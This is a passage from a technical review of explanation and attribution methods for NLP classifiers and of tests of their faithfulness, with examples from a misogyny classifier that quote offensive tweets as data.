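| Word | Ann, deletion | Ann, SHAP | Ann, SOC | David, deletion | David, SHAP | David, SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | −0.404 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.010 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| is | 0.154 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.080 | −0.38 | −0.11 |
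| in | 0.127 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.013 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| the | −0.126 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.058 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| kitchen | −0.243 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.067 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

SHAP and SOC both attribute the prediction to "Ann". SHAP gives "kitchen" as much weight as "Ann", which suggests that the classifier learned a stereotype from its training tweets. SOC gives "kitchen" only 0.07, less than it gives "the", although deleting "kitchen" lowers the probability by 0.243. Someone who relied on SOC alone could easily miss the stereotype.

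SHAP and SOC both give "David" a large negative score, which suggests that the name makes the sentence less likely to be flagged. These scores are harder to reconcile with what happens when the name is deleted. Without a name, "is in the kitchen" has a probability of about 0.13. Adding "David" leaves this almost unchanged, while adding "Ann" raises it by 0.40.

The baseline can explain this for SHAP. In the "Ann" sentence, the SHAP scores add up to almost zero, so the fully masked text must have scored close to the output of 0.53. In the "David" sentence, SHAP starts from about the same baseline, and "David" receives part of the fall to 0.14. Deletion compares the full sentence with "is in the kitchen", which already scores 0.13, so the name can hardly lower the score further.

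SOC has no fully masked baseline, but it varies the words around the name, so its negative score may reflect other sentences in which "David" lowers the probability. Neither score is necessarily wrong, but neither measures the effect of "David" in this sentence.

### Slurs that score high but can be deleted

The classifier labelled one tweet misogynous with a probability of 0.78, although the tweet was calling a man a "pussy boy". The tokenizer splits "pussy" into "pu" and "ssy". SHAP gives these pieces scores of 0.52 and 0.28, while SOC gives them 0.03 and 0.51. Deleting the first piece lowers the probability by only 0.002, and deleting the second lowers it by 0.356, so SOC's scores match the effects of deletion better than SHAP's do. The two methods' disagreement mostly disappears if the scores for the two pieces are added together, because the slur then dominates both explanations.

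Attanasio and colleagues also checked this word in the rest of the test set. The classifier wrongly flagged 93% of harmless tweets containing it, compared with 49% of all harmless tweets. These rates are stronger evidence than any individual explanation because they cover many tweets and don't depend on an explanation method.

A second tweet, "suck a dick and choke you bitch", was correctly flagged with a probability of 0.90.

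| | suck | dick | bitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −0.0002 | 0.008 | −0.134 |
| SHAP | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| SOC | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Attanasio and colleagues may be too harsh in concluding that the explanations are faithful for "bitch" but not for the other two slurs. Deleting "bitch" still leaves a probability of about 0.77, so the remaining words are enough for the label. The classifier may be acting like the invented one for which either word is enough. There, deleting a single word had no effect, but SOC correctly gave both words high scores.

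Deleting two slurs together would help to show whether the high scores are mistakes, but Attanasio and colleagues report only single deletions. The scores would be mistakes if the probability hardly moved. A much larger fall than the single deletions suggest would mean that each slur had kept the probability high when the other was deleted.

### The Italian interjection

The most puzzling scores are for "porca puttana che gran pezzo di figa", roughly "holy shit, what a nice piece of ass". Attanasio and colleagues regard the sentence as misogynous, but the classifier gave that label a probability of only 0.03. The first two words, literally "pig slut", are a common Italian interjection that people use to express surprise or annoyance, not to insult a woman.

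Deleting "porca" raises the probability by 0.947, and deleting "puttana" raises it by 0.797, so the classifier seems to treat the sentence as harmless only when both words are present. But SHAP gives "porca" −0.69 and "puttana" only −0.01.

Attanasio and colleagues also explained the sentence without "porca", which lets us calculate the probability for every combination of the two words with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

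| Words kept from the interjection | Probability of "misogynous" |
|---|---|
| "porca puttana" | 0.03 |
| "puttana" only | 0.97 |
| "porca" only | 0.83 |
| Neither | 0.98 |

The following analysis is not in the original paper. If these two words were the only ones that could be absent, "porca" would lower the probability by 0.15 when added first and by 0.94 when added second, so its Shapley value would be about −0.55. The same calculation gives about −0.40 for "puttana". The two words have slightly different effects, but a split of 55 to 40 is far from 69 to 1.

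The approximation is one possible cause of the very low score for "puttana", because Partition SHAP scores only the combinations that its tree allows. However, it splits an effect that requires exactly two words equally between them, wherever they are in the tree. An effect that requires three words can be split unevenly. If one word is in the first block and the other two are in the second, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼. This could double one word's share relative to another's but would not by itself reduce the score for "puttana" to almost nothing.

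A limit on the number of runs is also an unlikely cause. According to the SHAP documentation, the partition method and the exact method give the same answer for the same tree if there is no limit, and a sentence of seven tokens has only 128 subsets. The SOC scores are also evidence against the tree as the cause, because SOC doesn't use a tree and its scores are similarly lopsided, at −0.56 and −0.07.

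A better explanation is that SHAP also removes the other words. "Puttana" on its own is an insult, so it may raise the probability of "misogynous" when "porca" is absent and little else is left in the text. This rise would cancel out the large drop that "puttana" causes when "porca" is present, as the two effects of "interesting" did in "not interesting". The rise cannot be seen in the full sentence because the probability without the interjection is already 0.98.

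The scores for the shortened sentence support this. With "porca" removed, SHAP gives "puttana" a score of 0.15, which means the word raises the probability on average, but deleting it from that sentence changes the probability by only 0.01.

SOC could produce a similar split for a different reason. Its language model may often restore "puttana" after "porca", since the phrase is so common, but restore "porca" before "puttana" less often, since "puttana" can follow many other words. The score for "porca" would then mostly reflect sentences that contain the whole interjection, while the score for "puttana" would mostly reflect sentences that don't. Counting how often the language model restores each word would test this.

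The score of −0.01 is misleading because it suggests that removing "puttana" would not change the label, when in fact it does. SOC can also score phrases, and a score for "porca puttana" would have been informative here, but Attanasio and colleagues report only the scores of single tokens.

### How strong is the case for SHAP and SOC?

Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and SOC for explaining misogyny classifiers and advise against gradients and attention. This advice can be roughly checked against their published scores, which cover seven texts if the versions with "David" and without "porca" are counted separately. The table below shows how often each method gave its largest score, ignoring the sign, to the token whose deletion had the largest effect. It also shows how often the sign was right for the 14 tokens whose deletion changed the probability by at least 0.05.

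| Method | Most important token, out of 7 | Correct sign, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 6 | No signs |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 4 |
| SHAP | 5 | 12 |
| SOC | 6 | 14 |

SOC does best by this count, though it has an advantage because it also measures what happens when words are removed. Plain gradients find the most important token as often as SOC does, but their scores are all positive, so they cannot show that "porca" made the sentence look harmless.

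Integrated gradients get the sign right for all three Italian tokens but for only one of the 11 English ones, which is worse than guessing. Reversing every English sign would make ten of the 11 correct, so the scores seem to contain information. An unsuitable baseline or some other detail of the set-up might be responsible for the errors. These results are a reason to distrust this configuration, but not to reject integrated gradients in general, especially since the method did reasonably well in the DecompX experiments.

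Seven texts are too few to rank the methods, and Attanasio and colleagues chose them. They wrote most of the texts and took two from the test set, rewording those two to protect people's privacy. The paper gives no average over the 2,000 test tweets. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissecting Deep Language Models* (2022), Attanasio calls the examples a qualitative study but says that "quantitative results" support SHAP and SOC. The thesis chapter contains the same examples and no larger test.

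The two standards also have problems. Attanasio and colleagues judged plausibility by their own expectations, and their deletion test assumes linearity, which the Italian interjection clearly breaks. They also treat gradients inconsistently. In their method section, they exempt gradients from the deletion test because researchers commonly consider them faithful, but they conclude that gradients failed to give faithful explanations.

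*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a later toolkit by some of the same researchers, partly fills the gap by automatically calculating several measures of faithfulness and plausibility. One of their examples is "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.92. They removed increasing shares of the words each method ranked highest and averaged the fall in probability. The average fall was 0.41 for SHAP, which attributed the prediction mostly to the two occurrences of "great", and 0.34 for plain gradients. It was 0.05 or less for LIME and the two versions of integrated gradients.

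They also averaged the measures over ten posts from HateXplain. SHAP was the most faithful overall, but plain gradients agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked. Ten posts are again a small sample, but the result for plain gradients fits the count above, in which they did better than the benchmark's conclusion suggests. The toolkit does not include SOC, so its results can't confirm that half of the recommendation.

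In 2022, Attanasio and colleagues planned to add human annotators to their benchmark. Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026) asked users to evaluate three explanation methods for a misogyny classifier in *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English*. Part of the evaluation tested whether the explanations helped users predict the classifier's outputs.

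### What an edit would add

Attanasio and colleagues also named input editing, and MiCE in particular, as future work. No published study appears to have run MiCE, SHAP, SOC and HTA on the same sentences, so the rest of this section discusses what an edit could reveal rather than actual MiCE results.

The classifier gets four of the seven texts wrong, and Ross and colleagues suggest debugging such errors as one use of MiCE. Deleting "woman" from the compliment leaves an incomplete sentence, "You are a smart". A MiCE edit would keep the sentence fluent and show a replacement that makes the classifier accept it. If replacing "woman" with "person" worked but replacing it with "girl" did not, the classifier would seem to react to words for women in general rather than to "woman" in particular. Establishing this would take several edits.

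Changing "Ann" to "David" is already a contrastive edit, made by hand, and this one-word change flips the label. The edit alone cannot show whether "Ann" raised the probability or "David" lowered it. Deleting the name shows that "Ann" raised it, because the sentence scores about the same with no name as with "David".

For the Italian sentence, replacing either word of the interjection would probably change the prediction, since deleting either one does. An edit that replaced "puttana" would show that the word matters, despite its SHAP score of −0.01. But MiCE reports only its smallest edit, so a user who saw "porca" replaced would not learn that "puttana" was equally necessary. Asking for several different edits would reduce this risk.

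The tweet with several slurs might need a larger edit, since no single deletion brings its probability below 0.77. If MiCE had to replace two or three slurs to change the label, that would be direct evidence, which single deletions cannot provide, that the remaining slurs keep the probability high when one is deleted.

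## Tests that delete words and watch the prediction

The misogyny benchmark checked its explanations by deleting single words from seven texts. Researchers have automated this kind of check so they can apply it to thousands of texts. They delete the words an explanation ranks highest, run the classifier again and record how far the prediction falls.

### Three measures and an example

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for the full text $x$, and let $E$ be the set of words that an explanation ranks highest. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two common measures:

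$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus E), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(E).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the top words are deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top words remain, so lower is better. Both are averages over several sizes of $E$, from 5% to 50% of the words.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is a similar average for words removed one after another. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give it as

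$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{1..k})\bigr],$$

averaged over all texts, where $x_{1..k}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words and $L$ is the largest number of words removed.

Suppose a classifier labels "A dull and tedious film" negative with a probability of 0.95, and gives these invented probabilities for parts of it:

| Words | Probability without them | Probability with only them |
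|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| "dull", "tedious" | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| "dull", "film" | 0.83 | 0.91 |

One explanation ranks "dull" first and "tedious" second, while another ranks "dull" first and "film" second. Averaged over deleting one and two words, comprehensiveness is 0.325 for the first explanation and 0.11 for the second. The AOPC values are 0.217 and 0.073. Sufficiency is similar for both, at 0.035 and 0.045, because "dull" is almost enough by itself to produce the prediction. Deleting only the top-ranked word would give both explanations the same score, since the importance of "tedious" appears only after "dull" is deleted.

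### Which explanations these tests can judge

SHAP and SOC both score every word, so both produce a ranking to test. The tests use only this ranking, so doubling every score wouldn't change the results. It also doesn't matter to the tests that SHAP scores add up to the output. The tests don't use SOC's phrase scores either, although Jin and colleagues designed SOC to provide them.

A MiCE edit doesn't rank words, and it has already changed the label, so a change in the prediction is no further evidence. Deleting the words that MiCE replaced would test something different, because changing a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 can reverse a prediction even if deleting the rating would not. The minimality check described earlier, which undoes parts of the edit, is a better test for MiCE.

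HTA measures each word's share of a hidden state, not its effect on the label. In the earlier example with words A and B, A had an 83% share of the hidden state but no effect on the score. Deleting A would leave the prediction unchanged, so HTA would fail the test even though its measurement was correct. A fair test would measure how the hidden state changes when a word is removed.

### Gradients did best in an early comparison

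Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first large comparisons in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the classifier's performance curve. A smaller area means performance fell sooner. The table shows their results for BERT, averaged over five trained copies. The sentence pairs come from e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI dataset of premises and hypotheses.

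| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient × input, average | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |

The Shapley score for sentence pairs is identical to the random score, including the standard deviation, so it may be a copying error. Correcting it would probably not change the ranking much. With the two older kinds of network in the study, Shapley sampling scored between 51 and 52 on the same data, and gradient norms scored between about 32 and 38.

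Plain gradients did equally well whether each token's score was the norm or the average of its numbers. Gradient × input did well with the norm, but averaging, which can let positive and negative values cancel out, made its ranking no better than random. The results of Atanasova and colleagues therefore favour only some gradient methods over Shapley sampling.

Shapley sampling also took about 330 times as much computation as the gradient norms on the sentence pairs and about 4,500 times as much on the film reviews, which average 835 tokens.

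On the film reviews, masking the words that Shapley sampling or occlusion ranked highest harmed the classifier less than masking random words did, and even the best method only equalled the random ranking. Random masking must be harming the classifier in some way besides removing the most important evidence.

Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, compared SHAP with attention, which is easier to outperform. They removed the top-ranked words from film reviews and tweets and found SHAP more faithful for all four transformers they tried. This supports the case against attention but doesn't show how SHAP compares with gradients or SOC. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, and deleting words from a harmless tweet will seldom make it hateful.

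### Differences between gender groups

An average over all texts can hide differences between groups of people. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of texts about men and women. It tested SHAP, LIME and four gradient methods on five language models, using seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and robustness to small changes in the input.

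Some of the data came from GECO, which contains pairs such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and "He is cynically false about his childhood", and the classifier has to identify the gender. In another dataset, it has to decide whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype. A third dataset consists of criminal records turned into short texts, which the classifier uses to predict reoffending.

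There were 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, counting each training run separately. The two groups differed significantly in 72.4% of them, and in 54.8% the difference was also large enough to matter by a common rule of thumb (a Cohen's d of at least 0.2). That second share was 59% for SHAP, 51.3% for plain gradients and 49% for integrated gradients.

To rule out biased training data, Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, where the paired sentences are perfectly balanced. More than 80% of these runs still showed a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

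That conclusion is doubtful for comprehensiveness on GECO. Masking the gendered words makes the two sentences in a pair identical, so the classifier must give both the same output. Suppose it gives the correct label probability 1 for both original sentences and gives "female" probability $q$ for the masked sentence. Comprehensiveness is then $1-q$ for the sentence about a woman and $q$ for the sentence about a man. With $q = 0.7$, the values are 0.3 and 0.7, although the explanation identified exactly the right words in both. The values are equal only if $q = 0.5$, which balanced training data does not guarantee.

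This argument doesn't cover the gaps in complexity and robustness, or the gaps in the criminal records, which are not in matched pairs. An auditor still has good reason to check explanation quality separately for each group. But a gap in a deletion score may come from how the classifier responds to masked text, so it can appear even when the explanations are equally good.

### Masked texts are unlike the training data

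A classifier's training data usually contains no texts with half their words masked. If the classifier's confidence falls on such a text, it could be because evidence is missing or because the text is unlike the training data.

Hase and colleagues think that this common objection needs a better argument. For one trained classifier, the replaced words clearly caused the fall, because nothing else changed. Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to show how the classifier learned to use words as evidence. A classifier has not learned from data how to handle masked texts, so its output on them depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights.

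They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two copies of the classifier both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9. The occlusion score of "good" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

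Crothers and colleagues found such differences in real classifiers. They ranked tokens with integrated gradients and replaced them one by one with a token for unknown words until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens replaced, and a text whose label never changes scores 0.

| | Film reviews (SST-2) | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
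|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Label never changed, BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Label never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

The two classifiers detect toxic language in Wikipedia comments with almost equal accuracy, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa usually kept its label, which is sensible, but BERT scored higher on fidelity because it changed its label on 91% of the texts. It must therefore have called most of the harmless comments toxic once they were full of unknown-word tokens.

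The same study shows that a prediction can recover as the text becomes less meaningful. A classifier rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with a probability of 0.991. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 0.717. Replacing "The" and "and" as well, which left only "words", raised it to 0.948.

Crothers and colleagues also compared the vectors inside the classifiers before and after masking. In short film reviews, replacing two tokens moved the vectors far from those of ordinary reviews. They conclude that researchers can use deletion scores to compare explanations of one classifier but should not use them to rank classifiers by interpretability.

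Even for a single classifier, the method of removing words affects how much accuracy drops. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost. Using the mask token or blocking attention to the removed positions reduced accuracy the least. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points worse for BERT on SST-2.

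Averaging over words suggested by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that the inputs are off-distribution, but here the language model might be producing normal sentences that need a different label, for example by filling a gap in a hostile review with "wonderful".

### Deletion judged by deletion

A method that scores words by deleting them, such as occlusion, has an advantage in a test that deletes words. If the test removes one word, and removes it the same way occlusion does, no ranking can beat occlusion's. This is because occlusion ranks first the word whose removal lowers the output most, and the test measures that same drop. Pham and colleagues found a similar advantage when they changed the test of input marginalisation from replacing words to deleting them.

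Occlusion's advantage shrinks when the test removes words differently from the way occlusion does. Atanasova and colleagues used zeros to calculate occlusion scores, but their test used mask tokens and removed at least a tenth of the tokens at a time, and occlusion did badly.

Hase and colleagues tested methods that optimise the measure directly. Their random search tries many random sets of words, calculates the sufficiency or comprehensiveness of each, and keeps the best. Each method could run the classifier up to about 1,000 times. Random search had better sufficiency than LIME, a close relative of Kernel SHAP, in nine of ten comparisons. A refined version, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets and keeps any change that improves the measure. It was the only method that consistently beat random search.

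These searches find words that score well on the test, which is useful if the test is sound. If the classifier behaves erratically on fragments of text, the searches will also find fragments that score well because of that erratic behavior.

Crothers and colleagues point out that avoiding multiple deletions doesn't remove the circularity. A test that changes each word separately and compares the effects with an explanation's ranking is itself much like an explanation method, so it would mostly measure how well two explanations match.

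### Training the classifier on masked texts

If masked texts are the problem, developers can include them in the training data. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, which keeps the label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared.

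The scores of the explanations changed too. These are the results for SNLI, in percentage points:

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
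| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

Sufficiency is negative when the classifier is more confident about the fragment than about the full text. Even a random search could find such fragments for classifiers with ordinary training, but it typically could not for classifiers trained on masked texts. This is good evidence that ordinary classifiers are overconfident about fragments and that searches exploit this overconfidence.

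The training also changed the methods' ranking. Of the eight methods tested on SNLI, LIME ranked seventh by sufficiency before the change and fourth after it, although the gap to fifth place was small. A deletion test can therefore mislead even when it compares explanations of a single classifier.

Training on masked texts produces a new classifier, so this repair can't validate an explanation of one already in use. Because the masked texts keep their original labels, the classifier may also come to rely on accidental patterns in the dataset. For example, if all that remains of a hostile review is "film with", the classifier still learns to call it negative. Developers who can still choose how to train a classifier have good reason to try the method, but an outside auditor can't use it.

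### Generated replacements and decoder classifiers

Another fix is to fill the gaps with fluent text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, do this with an editor much like MiCE's. They mask the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and have the editor fill the gaps with text meant to change the predicted label. If the label doesn't change, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. The smaller the share needed, the more faithful they consider the explanation.

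The test is designed for decoder language models. Unlike BERT, a decoder predicts the next token from the tokens before it, so to classify a text, it reads the text and then predicts a word such as "positive". This changes deletion tests in two ways.

The label word competes with the whole vocabulary, so deleting a token could lower the probability of "positive" because an irrelevant word has become more likely, not because the model now favours "negative". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore explain why the model prefers one label word to another by subtracting each token's score for the rival label from its score for the predicted one.

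The other change is that masks are more foreign to a decoder, whose training consists of predicting the next token and not of filling gaps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and one tuned to follow instructions in general. They called a text off-distribution if the model found it less predictable than 99% of the original texts. These are the percentages of altered film review sentences that crossed this line when a gradient norm chose the words:

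| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Text from three editors | 0.4 to 1.1 | 1.4 to 8.3 |
| Nothing (words deleted) | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Attention blocked | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 |

When Kernel SHAP chose the words to delete, 81.4% of the resulting texts were off-distribution for the instruction-tuned model, compared with 19.9% for the other explanation. An ordinary deletion test would therefore have compared the two explanations on sets of texts with very different off-distribution rates.

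The low percentages for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring than they look, because the model may no longer detect strange text. Fine-tuning can make a model lose what it learned about ordinary language, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh themselves note. However, the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that Crothers and colleagues studied represented masked texts very differently from ordinary ones.

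The next table gives the average percentage of tokens masked with the smallest of the three editors. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
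| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

Kernel SHAP did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model. This fits the poor results for Shapley sampling in 2020, but two other explanations are possible. Kernel SHAP may have sampled too few subsets of words, which can make its ranking close to random. The test may also favour gradient norms, because an editor needs places where a new word will change the output. A gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is at each position, while SHAP measures how much the existing word contributed.

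Using edits instead of deletions may therefore replace one circularity with another. The editor can also change the label by inserting a strong word, regardless of what was there before. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh list this kind of shortcut among their limitations.

For the instruction-tuned model, all the methods were close to the random ranking, and none consistently beat it on AG News. This test gives little evidence that any of these word scores are faithful when a developer uses a general chat model as a classifier.

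### Holding the amount of text constant

A third repair, used by the measures Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness), removes words at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in both measures and proposed a correction in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

Every token needs a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the procedure keeps the embedding of token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero, which gives an altered text $x'$. For Soft-NC it keeps the embedding with probability $1-s_i$, which gives $\bar{x}'$. Let $d(z)$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original text and for an altered text $z$, and let $d(0)$ be the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

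$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ d(0) - d(x')\bigr)}{d(0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d(\bar{x}')}{d(0)}.$$

Higher is better for both measures. But suppose an explanation gives every word a score of 0.99. Then $x'$ is almost the full text and $\bar{x}'$ is almost empty, so both measures are close to 1, although the explanation does not distinguish between the words.

In a test on film reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, a new method from Huang and Chan that combines gradients with attention, beat the random scores. It kept 62 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.138.

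Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 average 0.5. If the target is 0.34, $\alpha$ is 2 and the new scores are 0.64 and 0.04. The order of the words stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected number of them. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

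The evaluation covered nine sets of scores on Llama and Mistral, using three classification datasets and two text generation datasets. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models, as they should. The corrected Soft-NC works less well, since random scores still equalled or beat at least three other methods on each model.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average Soft-NC on both models, but on one of them it would rank fourth without BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where the values were several times larger than on the other datasets. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed at least half the words. It is unclear whether the methods ranked the top words badly or the model needs a lot of context to do its task.

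The correction makes the comparison fairer, but zeroed embeddings are still unlike anything in the training data, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. They did not test SHAP or SOC, whose scores can be negative and would first have to be converted to the range from 0 to 1. Taking absolute values would rank a word that strongly opposes the label near the top, while mapping the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 would rank it near the bottom, so the result could depend on the conversion.

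Dhaini and colleagues used soft measures without this correction. On GECO, more than 95% of the runs with these measures showed a significant gender difference. Some of that difference may come from how many words the procedure kept in sentences about men versus women.

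## Tests against planted answers and human judgement

Deletion tests measure how a classifier reacts to damaged text. Researchers can also test an explanation without damaging the text. One way is to arrange the training data so that they know in advance which words should decide the label, then check whether the explanation identifies those words. Another is to ask people to mark the important words, rate explanations, or guess what the classifier will do.

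### Sentences with known answers

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) introduced GECO, the dataset of gendered sentences that Dhaini and colleagues later used, in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. The classifier has to identify the version. Because the versions differ only in their gendered words, those words should decide the label.

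The task has two forms. In the easier one, all the gendered words change, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the harder one, only the words that refer to the subject change, so the male version is "He touches the heart of his Aunt", and the classifier has to distinguish the subject's gender from that of other people in the sentence.

The test measures how much of an explanation's total score falls on the planted words. If $s_j$ is the score of word $j$, scaled so that all the scores are at least 0 and add up to 1, and $h_j$ is 1 for a planted word and 0 for any other, the mass accuracy is

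$$\text{MA} = \sum_j s_j h_j.$$

On the harder task, an explanation that gives "She" 0.6 and "her" 0.1 scores 0.7, the same as one that gives "She" 0.7 and "her" 0. Wilming and colleagues wanted the two to score equally because a classifier may need only one of the two clues.

Wilming and colleagues tested eight methods on several versions of BERT: Kernel SHAP, GradSHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, plain gradients, gradient × input, and two other gradient methods, DeepLift and guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients did best on every version, and LIME and GradSHAP were also strong. Kernel SHAP was not among these leading methods, and the researchers plot its scores without discussing them.

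Scores were low overall. On the harder task, most methods stayed below 0.25, so they gave more than three-quarters of the total attribution to words outside the planted set. They often exceeded 0.25 on the easier task, but part of that gain comes from the larger planted set. In the example, scoring all seven words equally gives 3/7 (0.43) when "She", "her" and "Aunt" all count, and 2/7 (0.29) when "Aunt" does not.

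The planted answer may also be incomplete. The non-binary version reads "They touch", so with three labels the verb form is also a clue. But a sample entry in the dataset marks the verb "loves" as unimportant, so an explanation that correctly credited the verb would score lower. This problem does not arise if the classifier is given only male and female versions, and Wilming and colleagues describe the published files as containing only those two.

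### Is the answer about the data or about the classifier?

No method had higher mass accuracy on BERT than a baseline that does not use the classifier and instead scores each word by how strongly its use is associated with the label across the dataset. High mass accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

Wilming and colleagues openly call their standard "data-centric" and require only that a word with a clearly non-zero score be statistically associated with the label. Words that fail this requirement can still make a classifier more accurate. Suppose a detector of abusive tweets counts all the insults in a tweet and subtracts those inside quotation marks, and quoted insults are equally common in abusive and harmless tweets. Quotation marks then have no association with the label, but the detector needs them to count the unquoted insults correctly. A faithful explanation would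 give quotation marks a non-zero score, which this test would count as an error.

A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that BERT really uses words outside the planted set, such as "kitchen" in a sentence about a woman cooking. Wilming and colleagues think the second cause accounts for part of the shortfall, because BERT learned gender stereotypes from its original training text. As evidence, they compare versions of BERT with different parts trained on GECO. On the easier task, all the trained versions were at least 98.7% accurate, but explanations matched the planted words better when only the embeddings and the final layer had been trained than when the whole network had.

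That result is surprising if training on balanced data removes bias, because training also adjusted the embeddings in the fully trained version. The learning rates may explain it. The fully trained version used a rate of 0.000005, 2,000 times smaller than the 0.01 used for the version with fine-tuned embeddings, so its embeddings probably changed much less. Developers usually choose small learning rates when they fine-tune all of BERT, so the fully trained version is the closest to the classifiers in most of the studies described so far.

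Scores were much higher for a small network with a single attention layer, trained only on GECO. On that network, gradient × input almost equalled the baseline. This fits the idea that BERT's pretraining causes its low scores, but the small network also has far fewer layers that mix the words, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

### A phrase planted in a reading test

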